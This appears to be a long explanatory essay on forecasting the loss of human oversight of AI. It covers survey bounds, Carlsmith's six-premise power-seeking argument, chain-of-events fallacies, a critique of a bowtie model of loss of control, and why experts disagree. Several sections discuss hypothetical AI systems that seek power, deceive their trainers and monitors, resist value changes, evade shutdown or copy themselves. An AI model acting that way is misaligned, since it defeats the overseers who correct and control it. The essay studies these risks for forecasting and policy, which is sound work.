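A forecast of one event sets a lower limit on the probability of another only if the first cannot happen without the second. An AI researcher who gives a 10% chance of permanent, severe disempowerment or extinction through inability to control AI should give at least a 10% chance that human oversight in critical sectors will fail at some point, because people who had permanently lost control of advanced AI could hardly still be correcting it in hospitals and banks. This limit holds for anyone who accepts the 10%, but it has no date, and the survey's other wording would have halved it.

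The other surveys set no such lower limit, because a deadly AI accident can happen in a sector with excellent oversight, and an agent can escape from a laboratory without affecting any hospital. None of the surveys sets an upper limit either, because a sector could lose oversight with no deaths, no escaped agent and no human-level AI. An expert could therefore give 1% to every event in the table and 50% to the triage question without contradiction.

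| Respondents | Event | By when | Result | Distance from loss of oversight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI risk experts, Saeri and colleagues | Catastrophe from dangerous capabilities | September 2030 | Mean 21.5%; 12% with mitigations | Far: measures harm, including deliberate misuse |
| AI risk experts, Saeri and colleagues | Catastrophe from misaligned AI | September 2030 | Mean about 17%; 9% with mitigations | Far: requires both a misaligned system and catastrophic harm |
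| AI risk experts, Saeri and colleagues | Catastrophe from loss of human agency and autonomy | September 2030 | Mean between 5% and 10% with mitigations | Close in subject, but counts only catastrophic results |
| LEAP experts, superforecasters and public, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* | AI-driven event with 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage | End of 2050 | Medians 62%, 70% and 35% | Far: can happen while oversight works |
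| LEAP experts, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* | AI-related deaths of more than 10% of the world's population | 2050 | Median 1% with slow progress, 5% with rapid progress | Very far: extreme harm |
| US national security practitioners, Tkeshelashvili and colleagues | AI operates outside human control | Within ten years | Median 33% | Moderate: may be brief and outside any critical sector |
| AI researchers, Grace and colleagues | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | Date of 50% chance | 2047 | Far: a capability, with no condition on its use |
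| AI researchers, Grace and colleagues | Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply than people | Date of 50% chance | 2116 | Far: also a capability |
| AI researchers, Grace and colleagues | Extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment through inability to control AI | No date | Median 10% | Implies loss of oversight, but far more extreme |

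## Probabilities built from chains of events

When there is no survey on loss of oversight, a forecaster can split the event into steps, estimate the probability of each and multiply the results. This method, called decomposition, lets the forecaster consult the people who know most about each step.

For the triage question, she might choose three steps. AI systems take over most emergency triage in the country's public hospitals by the end of 2034 (60%). If they do, staff lose the time or information they need to overturn most of those decisions (50%). If both of these things happen, nobody restores effective review for twelve months (70%). The probability of all three is

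0.60 × 0.50 × 0.70 = 0.21.

The second and third figures are conditional on the earlier steps having happened. The 50% applies to staff in a country whose hospitals already rely on AI for triage. As long as the figures are conditional in this way, multiplying them introduces no error, so any error in the result comes from the figures themselves or from ways of losing oversight that the three steps leave out.

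### Carlsmith's six premises

In the best-known calculation of this kind, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) estimated the probability that AI systems will seek power, permanently disempower nearly all of humanity and so cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. This is a far more extreme event than loss of oversight. Carlsmith defines an existential catastrophe as an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to humanity. He considers systems that outperform the best people at tasks such as scientific research or military strategy, make and carry out plans, and understand what they could achieve with power over people.

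His argument has six premises, each conditional on the ones before it. Multiplying his probabilities gives 21% after three premises, 13.5% after four and about 5% after all six. He calls the estimate "highly-unstable" and warns that his premises are too imprecise for a prediction market. In May 2022 he raised the total to more than 10%. Raising only the probabilities of the third and fifth premises from 40% to 57% would be enough to double the total.

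Open Philanthropy, the funding organisation where Carlsmith then worked, commissioned reviews from 12 people. Their overall estimates ranged from 0.00002%, or one in five million, to more than 77%, with a median just under 3%. The lowest came from the philosopher David Thorstad. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) later examined the leading arguments for instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals would all find power useful. He concludes that none is strong enough to support a case like Carlsmith's.

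The forecasting company Good Judgment later asked a group of superforecasters about the same premises. The table compares their combined answers from May 2023 with those of Carlsmith, Thorstad and Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the most pessimistic reviewers.

| Premise, assuming the earlier ones | Carlsmith | Superforecasters | Thorstad | Kokotajlo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Such systems become possible and affordable to build | 65% | 80% | 75% | 77% |
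| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% | 20% | 90% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive | 40% | 58% | 0.1% | 75% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and do great damage, say over $1 trillion | 65% | 25% | 30% | 90% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5% | 0.5% | 95% |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% | 98% | 98% |
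| Product of the six answers | 5.1% | 0.2% | 0.00002% | 44% |
| Overall estimate given | 5% | 1% | 0.00002% | 65% |

Comparing the probabilities for each premise shows where these people disagree, which the totals alone would not. Thorstad is more confident than Carlsmith that such systems will become feasible. Nearly all of the gap between their totals comes from the third premise, where Thorstad's figure is 400 times lower, and the fifth, where it is 80 times lower. The superforecasters gave higher probabilities than Carlsmith for the first three premises and much lower ones for the last three. They expect the technology to arrive and to be hard to make safe, but they expect people to prevent or contain the damage.

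### When a long chain gives too low a number

Several reviewers worried about what the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky calls the multiple-stage fallacy, in which an analyst makes an event look unlikely by dividing it into many steps, a method that can work for almost any event. Carlsmith discusses three ways this can happen.

People find it hard to imagine fully that the earlier steps have already happened, so they treat the steps as more independent than they are. Suppose a country's hospitals will face either severe or mild pressure to cut costs, each with a 50% chance, and that oversight fails only if four steps all happen. Under severe pressure each step has an 80% chance, and under mild pressure 20%. Each step considered alone therefore has a 50% chance, and four such figures multiply to 6%. But the steps tend to happen together, so the true probability is

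½ × 0.8⁴ + ½ × 0.2⁴ ≈ 0.21.

Each completed step is further evidence of severe pressure, so a forecaster who allowed for this would give the four steps probabilities of 50%, 68%, 76% and 79%. If she forgets to adjust, her estimate of the probability that all four happen will be less than a third of what it should be.

People are also reluctant to call anything nearly certain. A comment on the LessWrong page *reviews of is power seeking ai an existential risk* describes a hypothetical analyst who adds ten trivial conditions to her forecast, such as the universe not being destroyed in the meantime. If modesty stops her from giving any of them more than 99%, the ten conditions reduce her estimate by about a tenth. With a limit of 90%, they would reduce it by almost two thirds.

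Finally, the event can happen by a route outside the chain. If the triage forecaster had assumed that a nursing shortage causes the change, she would have left out hospitals that drop review to save money. Carlsmith accepts that his total is a lower bound for this reason. For example, researchers might build a dangerous system out of curiosity even if nobody had a strong incentive to build one. Other routes may also help explain why Kokotajlo gave an overall estimate of 65% when his six answers multiply to 44%.

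A few of the superforecasters' other answers suggest that a shorter chain may produce a higher estimate. They gave a 40% chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human-level abilities across most tasks, by 2070. If AGI arrives by then, they gave a 6% chance that out-of-control AGI causes an existential catastrophe by 2200. These multiply to 2.4%, twelve times the product of their six answers. But the later deadline leaves 130 more years for a catastrophe, so the number of steps may explain only part of the difference.

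The same habits raise the estimated risk if the chain describes success. Suppose keeping oversight of triage requires five things to go right, such as good training and honest suppliers, and a cautious forecaster gives each an 80% chance. The chance that all five go right is then 33%, which leaves a 67% chance of losing oversight. Nate Soares, the reviewer with the highest estimate, argued that survival needs many things to go right. He used three premises instead of six and gave them 85%, 95% and 95%. He and Carlsmith therefore disagree partly about which outcome depends on a long chain of events.

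### What a single guess hides

Estimating the probability directly avoids the multiplication, but the outcome still requires every step to happen. Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% chance that human oversight of triage will be lost, without breaking it down. When asked about the steps, she gives a 40% chance that AI takes over most triage and a 30% chance that, if it does, staff can no longer review its decisions effectively. These two answers limit the total to 12%, before she considers whether the situation would last a year. She has to change at least one of her three numbers, and she would not have noticed the conflict without the breakdown.

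This is essentially Carlsmith's reply. He grants that long chains can mislead, but points out that a forecast with very few premises can hide how many things have to happen for it to come true. In an online discussion of the report, *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, he adds that giving up decomposition would not solve the problem. As a precaution, he wrote an appendix that restates the argument with fewer premises and also in terms of things turning out well, and then made his probabilities agree across all the versions.

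That check takes little time, and any forecaster can do it. She can estimate the event's probability directly, then with three steps, then with six, and look for the reason if the answers differ. If the six-step figure is much lower, she may have forgotten to assume at each step that the earlier steps had happened. If the direct figure is much higher, she may have been thinking about how bad the event would be rather than how likely it is. If all three estimates agree, her beliefs are consistent but may still be wrong.

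### Why a detailed story seems more likely than it is

Readers of a chain can make the opposite mistake and overestimate its probability. One prediction might be that a country's hospitals will lose effective review of triage by 2035. A more detailed one might be that a nursing strike in 2029 will lead the health ministry to sign a contract with a single supplier, hospitals will cut triage staff to pay for it, and by 2035 nobody will be able to overrule the software. The detailed prediction is easier to believe because it gives reasons, but it is less probable. Whenever it comes true, the first one does too, and the first can also come true in many other ways.

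The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman tested professional forecasters for this error at a conference in Istanbul in 1982. Some estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Others estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two powers would then suspend relations. The average estimate was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion followed by a suspension. AI Impacts found a similar pattern among AI researchers when one version of its question about a catastrophe named the cause.

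The error is easy to make because an outcome does become more likely once something that could cause it has happened. Suppose the chance of losing oversight of triage is 20% overall but 40% if there is a severe shortage of nurses, and the chance of such a shortage is 30%. News of a shortage should double the forecast to 40%. But without that news, the chance of a shortage followed by a loss of oversight is only 30% × 40%, or 12%. Someone who reads a vivid account of a possible shortage may respond as if it had already happened and give a figure closer to 40%.

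Carlsmith has a related doubt about his own argument, which he describes as "a very specific way things could go". He suspects that such visions of the future are generally wrong, often in ways their supporters never discussed. A detailed scenario such as *AI 2027*, a fictional account published in 2025 of the next few years of AI development, can likewise help people see how events might connect and still be very unlikely to happen as written.

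Both errors can affect the same chain. The product of its probabilities can underestimate the total risk because the chain leaves out other routes, while readers still too readily believe the one route it describes.

### A bowtie with 23 inputs

A preprint posted without peer review on 10 June 2026 applies a more elaborate version of the method to the loss of human control over advanced AI by 2070. It uses a bowtie diagram, which safety engineers draw with an accident in the middle, its possible causes on the left and its consequences on the right. Barriers on the left might prevent the accident, and barriers on the right might limit the harm.

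The accident here is the loss of control over AI with "autonomous strategic agency", which is narrower than loss of oversight. The diagram has six threats: AI that rapidly improves itself, seeks power and resources, deceives the people who train it, resists changes to its values, gets around shutdown mechanisms, or serves malicious users. Each threat has two or three barriers, such as isolated test environments, safety audits and kill switches.

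For each threat, the model multiplies its probability by the probability that every barrier fails. Deception has a 20% chance, and its three barriers have failure probabilities of 60%, 50% and 45%. The contribution of deception is therefore

0.20 × 0.60 × 0.50 × 0.45 = 0.027, or 2.7%.

Adding the six contributions gives 12.4%. To allow for uncertainty, the preprint assigns a lowest, most likely and highest value to each of the 23 inputs (six threats and 17 barriers). For deception these are 15%, 20% and 30%. A computer draws a value for each input, calculates the total, and repeats this 1,000 times. The median total is 12.8%, and 90% of the totals lie between 11.3% and 14.4%.

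The preprint presents this narrow range as a sign that the result is robust under the model's assumptions. It contrasts the range with the 10% to 80% that one set of experts gave for loss of control in superintelligent systems. An interval of about three percentage points would be remarkably narrow for a forecast of an unprecedented event up to 44 years away.

### Why the interval is so narrow

The simulation draws each input independently, so in a typical run some inputs come out high and others low, and their errors largely cancel. With the preprint's ranges, the standard deviation of a single threat's contribution is roughly a fifth of its average. For the sum of all six threats it is only about a tenth, because high contributions from some threats often offset low ones from others. A million runs would give almost the same interval, because more runs reduce only the simulation's random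 noise.

The simulation treats every input as an independent guess, but real errors in these inputs would probably not cancel so neatly. The diagram uses training AI to follow human intentions as a barrier against three threats, and does the same with limits on computing power. If researchers are too optimistic about training AI to follow human intentions, they are too optimistic about it for all three threats.

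A test in the preprint shows how much this matters. Setting all six threat probabilities to their lowest values lowers the result to 8.2%, and setting them all to their highest raises it to 17.9%. That range is three times as wide as the published interval, even though the barriers' typical values stay the same. The table adds recalculations from the preprint's inputs.

| How the inputs vary | Result | What the range means |
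|---|---|---|
| All 23 drawn independently (published) | 11.3% to 14.4% | 90% of simulated results |
| Six threat probabilities moved together (published) | 8.2% to 17.9% | Lowest and highest threat values |
| All 23 rising and falling together (recalculated) | 6.4% to 23.5% | 90% of simulated results |
| All 23 at the bounds in the appendix (recalculated) | 4.3% to 30% | Extremes |
| All 23 at the ends of the typical ranges in the methods section (recalculated) | 1.1% to 96% | Extremes |

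The third row uses the same inputs and ranges as the first, except that when one input is unusually high, all the others are equally high within their own ranges. This makes the interval more than five times as wide. Perfect dependence and complete independence are equally unrealistic, so the width of a fair interval for this model would be somewhere between the two, but the simulation cannot show where.

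The last two rows show extremes rather than intervals, because the result reaches 30% or 4.3% only if every input is at its limit in the same direction. That is very unlikely even if the errors are closely linked. The methods section gives typical ranges of 5% to 30% for threats and 30% to 80% for the failure of preventive barriers, which are broader than the ranges used in the appendix. With these broader ranges, the model can produce results from about 1% to 96%. Its precision therefore comes from the appendix's narrower ranges and the assumption that errors in the inputs are unrelated.

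Dependence also affects the central estimate, because the barriers themselves may fail together. A system that can deceive its trainers may also be able to deceive the people who monitor it. If the three barriers against deception failed together as often as their individual figures allow, they would all fail in 45% of cases instead of 13.5%, and deception would contribute 9% instead of 2.7%. Applying the same assumption to all six threats would raise the total from 12.4% to 38%. On the other hand, the model overstates the total by adding the six threats as if only one could happen. A single system could seek power, deceive people and disable its off switch, and adding the three would then count one loss of control several times.

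The inputs also rest on thin evidence. According to the appendix, many were inferred from general remarks, with no direct quotation for the number. The 60% failure rate for isolated test environments comes partly from informal experiments in which one person played an AI and tried to talk another into letting it out. The appendix cites Carlsmith for a figure of about 65% for resistance to shutdown, but the two of his six premises that he puts at 65% concern the feasibility of advanced systems and power-seeking that does great damage. The preprint notes that its result agrees with published estimates of AI risk, but this agreement is weak evidence because several other inputs come from such estimates.

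The right side of the bowtie has a more basic problem, because its expected severity is supposed to assume that control has been lost, but the formula also multiplies each consequence by the probability of losing control. The preprint reports an expected severity of 1.85 on a scale from 1 to 10 and concludes that measures to limit the harm would work in most scenarios. The score is low mainly because loss of control is unlikely in the model, so it does not show that a loss of control would be mild. Without the probability of losing control, the central values add up to about 14 on the ten-point scale, since the formula adds the severities of six consequences that can happen together.

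### What risk modellers propose

Many specialists know about these problems. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports that most current models assume independent inputs, and that this is "rarely justified". The paper draws on a workshop with 22 experts in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance. It focuses on catastrophic misuse and some kinds of loss of control, but most of its advice also applies to a forecast about oversight.

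Modelling the links properly takes a lot of work, because the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of inputs. Five inputs form 10 pairs, while the 23 inputs on the left of the bowtie form 253, and nobody has data on more than a few of those. Jackson and colleagues therefore see a strong case for models with few inputs, and they warn that extra detail can create a false sense of accuracy when the data are poor. By that standard, the three-step chain for triage may be more useful than a diagram of every department in the hospital.

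They also recommend building several models with different structures. One model of triage could start from hospital budgets and another from staff skills. If the two gave estimates of 5% and 40%, the analyst could look for the assumption that causes the difference. Even then, both might show that regular tests with planted errors reduce the risk more than extra training does, which could be all a health ministry needs to know. Similar estimates would be more convincing if the models used different evidence. The bowtie and Carlsmith's chain are only partly independent, because one takes some of its numbers from the other.

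How good a model has to be depends on its purpose. Jackson and colleagues point out that a model covering only some of the routes to harm gives something like a lower bound. That may be enough for comparing safeguards, but a regulator deciding whether a system is safe enough needs an upper bound, which is much harder to justify. A ministry would therefore be wrong to treat the 21% from the triage chain as an upper bound on the risk.

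*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) models nine scenarios of AI-assisted cyberattacks. For one of them, ransomware attacks on small businesses, nine cybersecurity experts estimated how much AI would help the attackers, using a two-round Delphi study. To account for some of the dependence between steps, the team asked for the chance of success at each step assuming that the previous one had succeeded. It also tied the estimates to AI models' performance on standard tests.

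Each run of the simulation picks one expert at random and uses all of that expert's estimates. Suppose two experts assess a three-step attack, and one gives every step a probability of 90% while the other gives every step 30%. Multiplying the steps gives 73% for the first expert and 3% for the second, an average of 38%. If the simulation instead picked an expert at random for each step, the average would fall to 22%, and most runs would mix the optimist's estimates with the pessimist's. Using one expert per run keeps their disagreement visible, but it cannot correct a mistake that all nine experts share.

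The experts also differed in how well they judged their own uncertainty. Murray and colleagues checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their estimates were far from the group's average, as they might if they knew that most colleagues disagreed. The correlation was 0.8 for one expert and 0.08 for another, with a mean of 0.38. This check compares experts with the group and does not measure accuracy. One expert gave a figure three times lower than the baseline they were supposed to start from, and another gave the same answer for every level of AI capability. Estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the cost of an attack, varied much more than estimates of probabilities.

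The ransomware scenario alone required about 50 estimates from each expert, so the team also tried simulating five experts with different backgrounds using a language model. The model's probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average. Its estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower, and the increase in total risk implied by the human estimates could be more than ten times as large as the increase implied by the model's. The simulated experts' estimates also varied less than the human experts' did. A forecaster who relied on them could get another misleadingly narrow range, because all five came from the same model. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions at this stage.

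Forecasters can test some links in a chain that ends in an unprecedented event, though nobody can yet check the whole chain. Jackson and colleagues suggest comparing parts of a model with controlled experiments, and recording every assumption so that modellers know which numbers to revise when new evidence arrives. In the triage chain, the 50% chance that staff lose effective review is the easiest link to test first. A few hospitals that already use AI could plant errors and measure how many are corrected in time. If nurses corrected nine in ten, even on the busiest nights, the forecaster would have good reason to lower the 50%, though she would still have to guess whether they will do as well in 2034.

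## Why informed forecasters disagree

Two careful people can fill in the same three-step chain for triage and get 2% and 60%. They may be forecasting different events, with one counting any hospital whose nurses have only four seconds per patient and the other counting only hospitals with no nurses at triage. They may agree on the event but expect different facts, such as how many hospitals will buy the software by 2030. Or they may expect similar facts over the next few years but make different assumptions about how the world works, such as whether institutions usually correct their mistakes.

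A precise resolution criterion can quickly settle a disagreement about which event is being forecast, and new evidence should narrow a disagreement about facts. Disagreements that stem from different starting assumptions can persist even then. Sarma and colleagues, in their study for RAND, conclude that definitions explain only part of the dispute over when AI will reach human level. People with similar training, in the same organisations and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about dates and risks.

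### Three disputed questions, applied to triage

Sarma and colleagues trace the remaining dispute over human-level AI to three questions: whether present methods are enough, how fast AI will spread, and how fast it will speed up its own development. Each question also affects the forecast for triage. Language models drafted most of the study under the researchers' direction, so it is more useful as a description of the positions than as independent support for any of them.

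Developers have improved AI models largely by training them with more computing power and data. Some researchers expect this to work until AI matches people in most jobs. Others expect it to reach a limit, because models still fail on unfamiliar problems or because developers will run out of good text written by people (between 2026 and 2032, by one estimate). Rising test scores won't show who is right, since both sides expect them. A better test would be whether models that cost $10 billion or more to train can solve problems unlike those they were trained on.

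In an emergency department, an unfamiliar problem might be a patient whose heart attack feels like indigestion. If new models reliably recognise such cases, hospitals will have a stronger reason to let the software decide alone, and oversight could be lost earlier. If they don't, cautious hospitals will keep a clinician in charge for longer. How well models handle unfamiliar problems probably matters less for forecasts about triage than for forecasts about human-level AI, because most patients are routine and existing software may already be good enough for them. Better AI could also delay the loss of oversight, for example by showing a nurse another system's mistake.

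The speed of adoption probably matters more. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of launch, while electricity took decades to produce measurable gains in productivity. People who expect slow adoption point to regulation, liability and the work of reorganising a hospital. Those who expect fast adoption reply that very capable AI could do much of the reorganising itself.

The evidence so far is mixed. In a randomised trial that METR published in July 2025, experienced programmers were 19% slower with AI tools, although they believed the tools had made them 20% faster. Those tools are now old, but a hospital manager who makes the same mistake may hand over triage sooner than the real benefits justify. In 2016, AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists. The magazine Prospect reports that the Mayo Clinic in the United States now uses more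 than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology, and employs 55% more radiologists than it did then. A hospital can therefore adopt a lot of AI and still hire more experts, but these figures don't show how often those experts catch the software's errors. Faster adoption would bring forward the loss of oversight in triage only if hospitals gave up effective review when they installed the software.

Forecasters also disagree about what will happen once AI does much of the work of AI research. Some expect years of progress within months, perhaps inside companies before outsiders notice. Others expect fast but steady improvement, or bottlenecks, such as hardware, that AI cannot easily remove. The share of AI research that AI systems carry out would be useful evidence, but AI companies hold the best data on it. Even a rising share would be ambiguous, because developers may need more automation just to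 maintain the current pace of progress.

A sudden acceleration in AI progress would change the triage date only slightly if hospitals then took 20 years to reorganise. It would matter more if the new systems also removed obstacles to adoption. Rapid progress could also weaken oversight. A nurse may need months to learn which patients a program tends to misjudge, and she will never know it well enough to correct it if the supplier replaces it every few weeks.

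### Do failures tighten supervision, or does competition loosen it?

A forecast about oversight also depends on how organisations respond when AI makes a serious mistake. A visible failure can lead to stricter supervision, because it gives victims, journalists and courts something to act on and makes managers afraid of a repeat. For example, reliability rules for the grid were voluntary when the North American blackout of 2003 occurred. Congress provided for enforceable rules in 2005, and the first ones took effect in 2007, about four years after the blackout. The change has lasted.

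Competition can have the same effect. In October 2023 a driverless car from Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street. California suspended Cruise's permits within weeks, and General Motors stopped funding its robotaxis in December 2024. *Radical Optionality*, an essay on AI governance, says there is some merit in the view that the market rewards safe companies, but also warns that regulators built for slower change struggle to keep up.

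However, competition can also loosen supervision. Kolt (2024) argues that AI companies are under heavy pressure to outpace their rivals and are unlikely to bear the full social cost of the harm they cause. A hospital could face similar incentives. Removing a nurse from triage saves a salary every month, while patients bear most of the harm from a rare mistake. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, doubts that a legal requirement for human oversight would help much. He argues that if overseers don't understand the decisions and know they may lose their jobs for slowing things down, they will approve whatever the AI proposes, which would make their oversight nominal.

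Boeing's 737 MAX is evidence for both mechanisms. The US aviation regulator had let Boeing employees do much of the work of certifying the company's own aircraft. A congressional investigation found that competition with Airbus had put pressure on the programme and that the regulator's oversight had failed. After two crashes killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, the regulator grounded the aircraft and took back the job of approving each new plane for flight. In September 2025 it returned part of that job to Boeing.

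If hospitals follow the same pattern, a twelve-month loss of oversight is most likely during a long period without a scandal. Such periods may be common in emergency care, because bad triage is much harder to notice than a plane crash. A patient who dies after waiting too long was already ill, and her family may never learn that the software put her in the wrong category.

Some failures of AI companies' own systems have been slow to come to light, and a failure that nobody reports cannot lead to stricter supervision. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* argues that the Act's reporting duties have important gaps. To illustrate the risk of underreporting, it cites the RubyGems incident of May 2026 and the breach of an Australian health portal in June, both of which became known after the attack on Hugging Face.

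These cases show that both responses are possible, but we can't tell from a handful of famous accidents which is more common. For triage, the best evidence would be how hospitals respond to the first widely reported death caused by AI software. The forecast date should move later if they give nurses more time to check each decision, but barely move if they only add a signature to the form.

### How likely is gradual disempowerment?

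One of the highest published figures comes from David Duvenaud, a University of Toronto computer scientist who once led a safety evaluation team at Anthropic and co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*. In August 2025 he told Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, that he put the probability of "doom", a world in which almost everything he values has been destroyed, at 70% to 80% by 2100. The figure covers both sudden takeovers and gradual disempowerment, and he thinks the most likely future is a mixture of the two.

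His main reason is competition. He argues that every animal has had to evolve into something unrecognisable or die, and that avoiding that fate would be unprecedented. He also repeats the argument of *Gradual Disempowerment* that states will have less reason to treat people well once they no longer need their citizens' work. He expects politicians to keep promising human oversight and failing to deliver it, because a country that insisted on it would fall behind.

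Duvenaud thinks the early stages of the path to "doom" may be pleasant, with cheap goods and much better services, and that the danger may come only after the machine economy has grown so much that land or energy becomes scarce. If he is right, people could lose oversight, including the ability to correct hospital software, decades before anyone went hungry.

Most of Duvenaud's figure also depends on what he values. When Wiblin asked what his estimate would be if he considered a competitive future full of other intelligent beings good, he lowered it to between 5% and 10% without changing his predictions about competition. Someone who shared all those predictions could give a figure about ten times lower than his because she would be forecasting a different event.

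80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers that address major global problems, gives no probability in its profile of gradual disempowerment and describes itself as "very uncertain". It lists four reasons why the problem may not be pressing: advanced AI may help people solve it, disempowerment might not be so bad, it might not lead to an existential catastrophe, and there may be no good solutions. The first would make a loss of influence less likely, but a person who accepted the other three could still think it very likely that people will lose oversight.

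Critics of Kulveit and colleagues often object that people will own the AI systems and therefore control them. Mowshowitz attributes this view to the economist Tyler Cowen, along with the assumption that AI systems would have to coordinate with one another to be a threat. Mowshowitz supports the paper, so his account of Cowen's position may not be the most favourable. He replies that competition will push owners to let their systems act on their own, and he points out that the paper does not assume special coordination between AI systems.

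Wiblin put a similar objection to Duvenaud, that the profits from AI would flow back to its human owners. Duvenaud compared those owners to the English aristocrats who owned the land before the Industrial Revolution and still missed out on most of the new wealth. The analogy shows that ownership does not guarantee influence, but the aristocrats lost influence to other people, not to machines. Duvenaud admits that he has no "slam-dunk story" for why people could not live off a small share of the profits forever. Even if they could, that would not prove his critics right about oversight, because the owner of a hospital company can collect its dividends for years without being able to tell whether its triage software works.

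Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, expect a much slower change. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to transform society. In slides of the same title, Narayanan separates inventing a method from developing products and from their spread, and stresses the big gap between a good model and a useful product. One of his medical examples is a tool meant to warn hospitals of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It missed two thirds of cases in practice, and one of the signs it relied on was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to stay in control, with more and more jobs consisting of supervising AI.

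*AI is Not Normal Technology*, by oliviahelens, objects that even if AI's effects arrive gradually at first, AI may not continue to behave like earlier technologies. A forum post, *Is "AI as Normal Technology" a misnomer*, questions the theory's name and reports that Narayanan has described a fairly near future in which chief executives could leave most or all of their big decisions to AI. If that paraphrase is fair, his "normal" future could include a good deal of oversight in name only, because an executive who defers to AI on every major decision may soon be unable to judge any of them.

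Narayanan and Kapoor's optimism also depends on what governments do. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that society can become more resilient to AI risks without extraordinary measures such as restrictions on which models companies may release. But they acknowledge that governments have so far been reluctant to invest in resilience. Slow adoption would give hospitals and ministries more time to prepare, but they might not use it if that reluctance continues.

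### Eight weeks of argument

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tested whether long discussion would bring people who were sceptical about AI risk and experts who were concerned about it closer together. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes this adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. There were 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 concerned experts. Over eight weeks they read background material, debated online and by video, and looked for possible events before 2030 that would change their minds. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

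Their main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, which in this study meant human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. The gap shrank by about a fifth, from 24.9 percentage points to 19.9. This overstates the effect of the debate, because three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates attributed the change to policymakers and the public paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

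Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not seem to be the main reason they disagreed. The two groups also made similar forecasts about capability. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people's cognitive abilities in more than 95% of economically relevant fields, and the median concerned participant gave 88%.

The two groups disagreed far more about what would follow. The researchers asked when AI would displace humans as "the primary force that determines what happens in the future", with at least as much power over people as people had over other species in 2023. The median answer was 2045 in the concerned group and 2450 among the sceptics, three of whom, out of 11, answered "never". This event is far more extreme than a loss of oversight in hospitals, and some participants did not consider it bad.

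The sceptics argued that many important tasks would still need people, that robots would lag behind software, and that society might choose not to deploy powerful AI widely. They gave that last possibility a 20% chance by 2100, compared with the concerned group's 4%. The sceptics also expected society to respond well to early signs of harm. The concerned group thought that AI would speed up its own development and could act in the physical world through people and computer networks, without robots. The same questions about takeoff, adoption and institutional response affect the triage forecast.

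| Who | Event | Probability or date | What they expect of human control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duvenaud, interviewed by Wiblin | Destruction of almost everything he values | 70% to 80% by 2100 | Promises of oversight fail under competition |
| 80,000 Hours | Gradual disempowerment | No figure | Very uncertain |
| Narayanan and Kapoor, *AI as Normal Technology* | AI transforms society | No probability; takes decades | People stay in control and supervise AI |
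| Concerned experts, Rosenberg and colleagues | AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | Median 2045 | Displacement within decades |
| Sceptics, Rosenberg and colleagues | The same displacement | Median 2450; three of 11 said never | Society responds to early harm |

The two sides were closer when the researchers asked about a wider range of bad outcomes over the next 1,000 years, including a halving of the population or a severe fall in well-being. The concerned group gave these a 40% chance and the sceptics 30%. But the concerned group put most of its probability before 2100, while the sceptics spread theirs over the following centuries. Much of the apparent disagreement about whether AI will do great harm may therefore be about timing.

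### Why the gap stayed open

Facts that will be known by 2030 would not close much of the gap either. The most promising question was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid shutdown outside the laboratory. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that the answer would, on average, close only about 5% of the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant. The median sceptic gave such a finding a 1% chance and would have raised their estimate of the risk of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1% in response.

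The two sides would have responded differently to some developments. If experts agreed on a theoretical way to make AI systems reliably follow human intentions, the median concerned participant would have lowered their risk estimate from 25% to 2%, while the median sceptic would not have changed theirs. If AI made the world economy grow by more than 15% in a year, ten of the 22 participants would have raised their estimates, eight would have lowered them and four would not have changed them. Some considered such growth a sign that people could control powerful AI, and others a sign that dangerous AI was on its way. Each group said that the most informative event before 2030 would be a change of mind among people it already trusted.

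Starting assumptions can have this effect even when nobody makes a mistake. Suppose two forecasters estimate the probability that a country's hospitals will give up effective review of triage. One starts at 1% and the other at 50%. A test then finds that nurses miss most planted errors, and both forecasters agree that this result is three times as likely if the hospitals will give up review as if they won't. Each therefore triples her odds. The first forecaster's odds rise from 1:99 to 3:99, or about 3%, and the second's rise from 1:1 to 3:1, or 75%. The gap between their forecasts has grown from 49 to 72 percentage points. After five independent results of the same strength, counting this one, their forecasts would be 71% and 99.6%.

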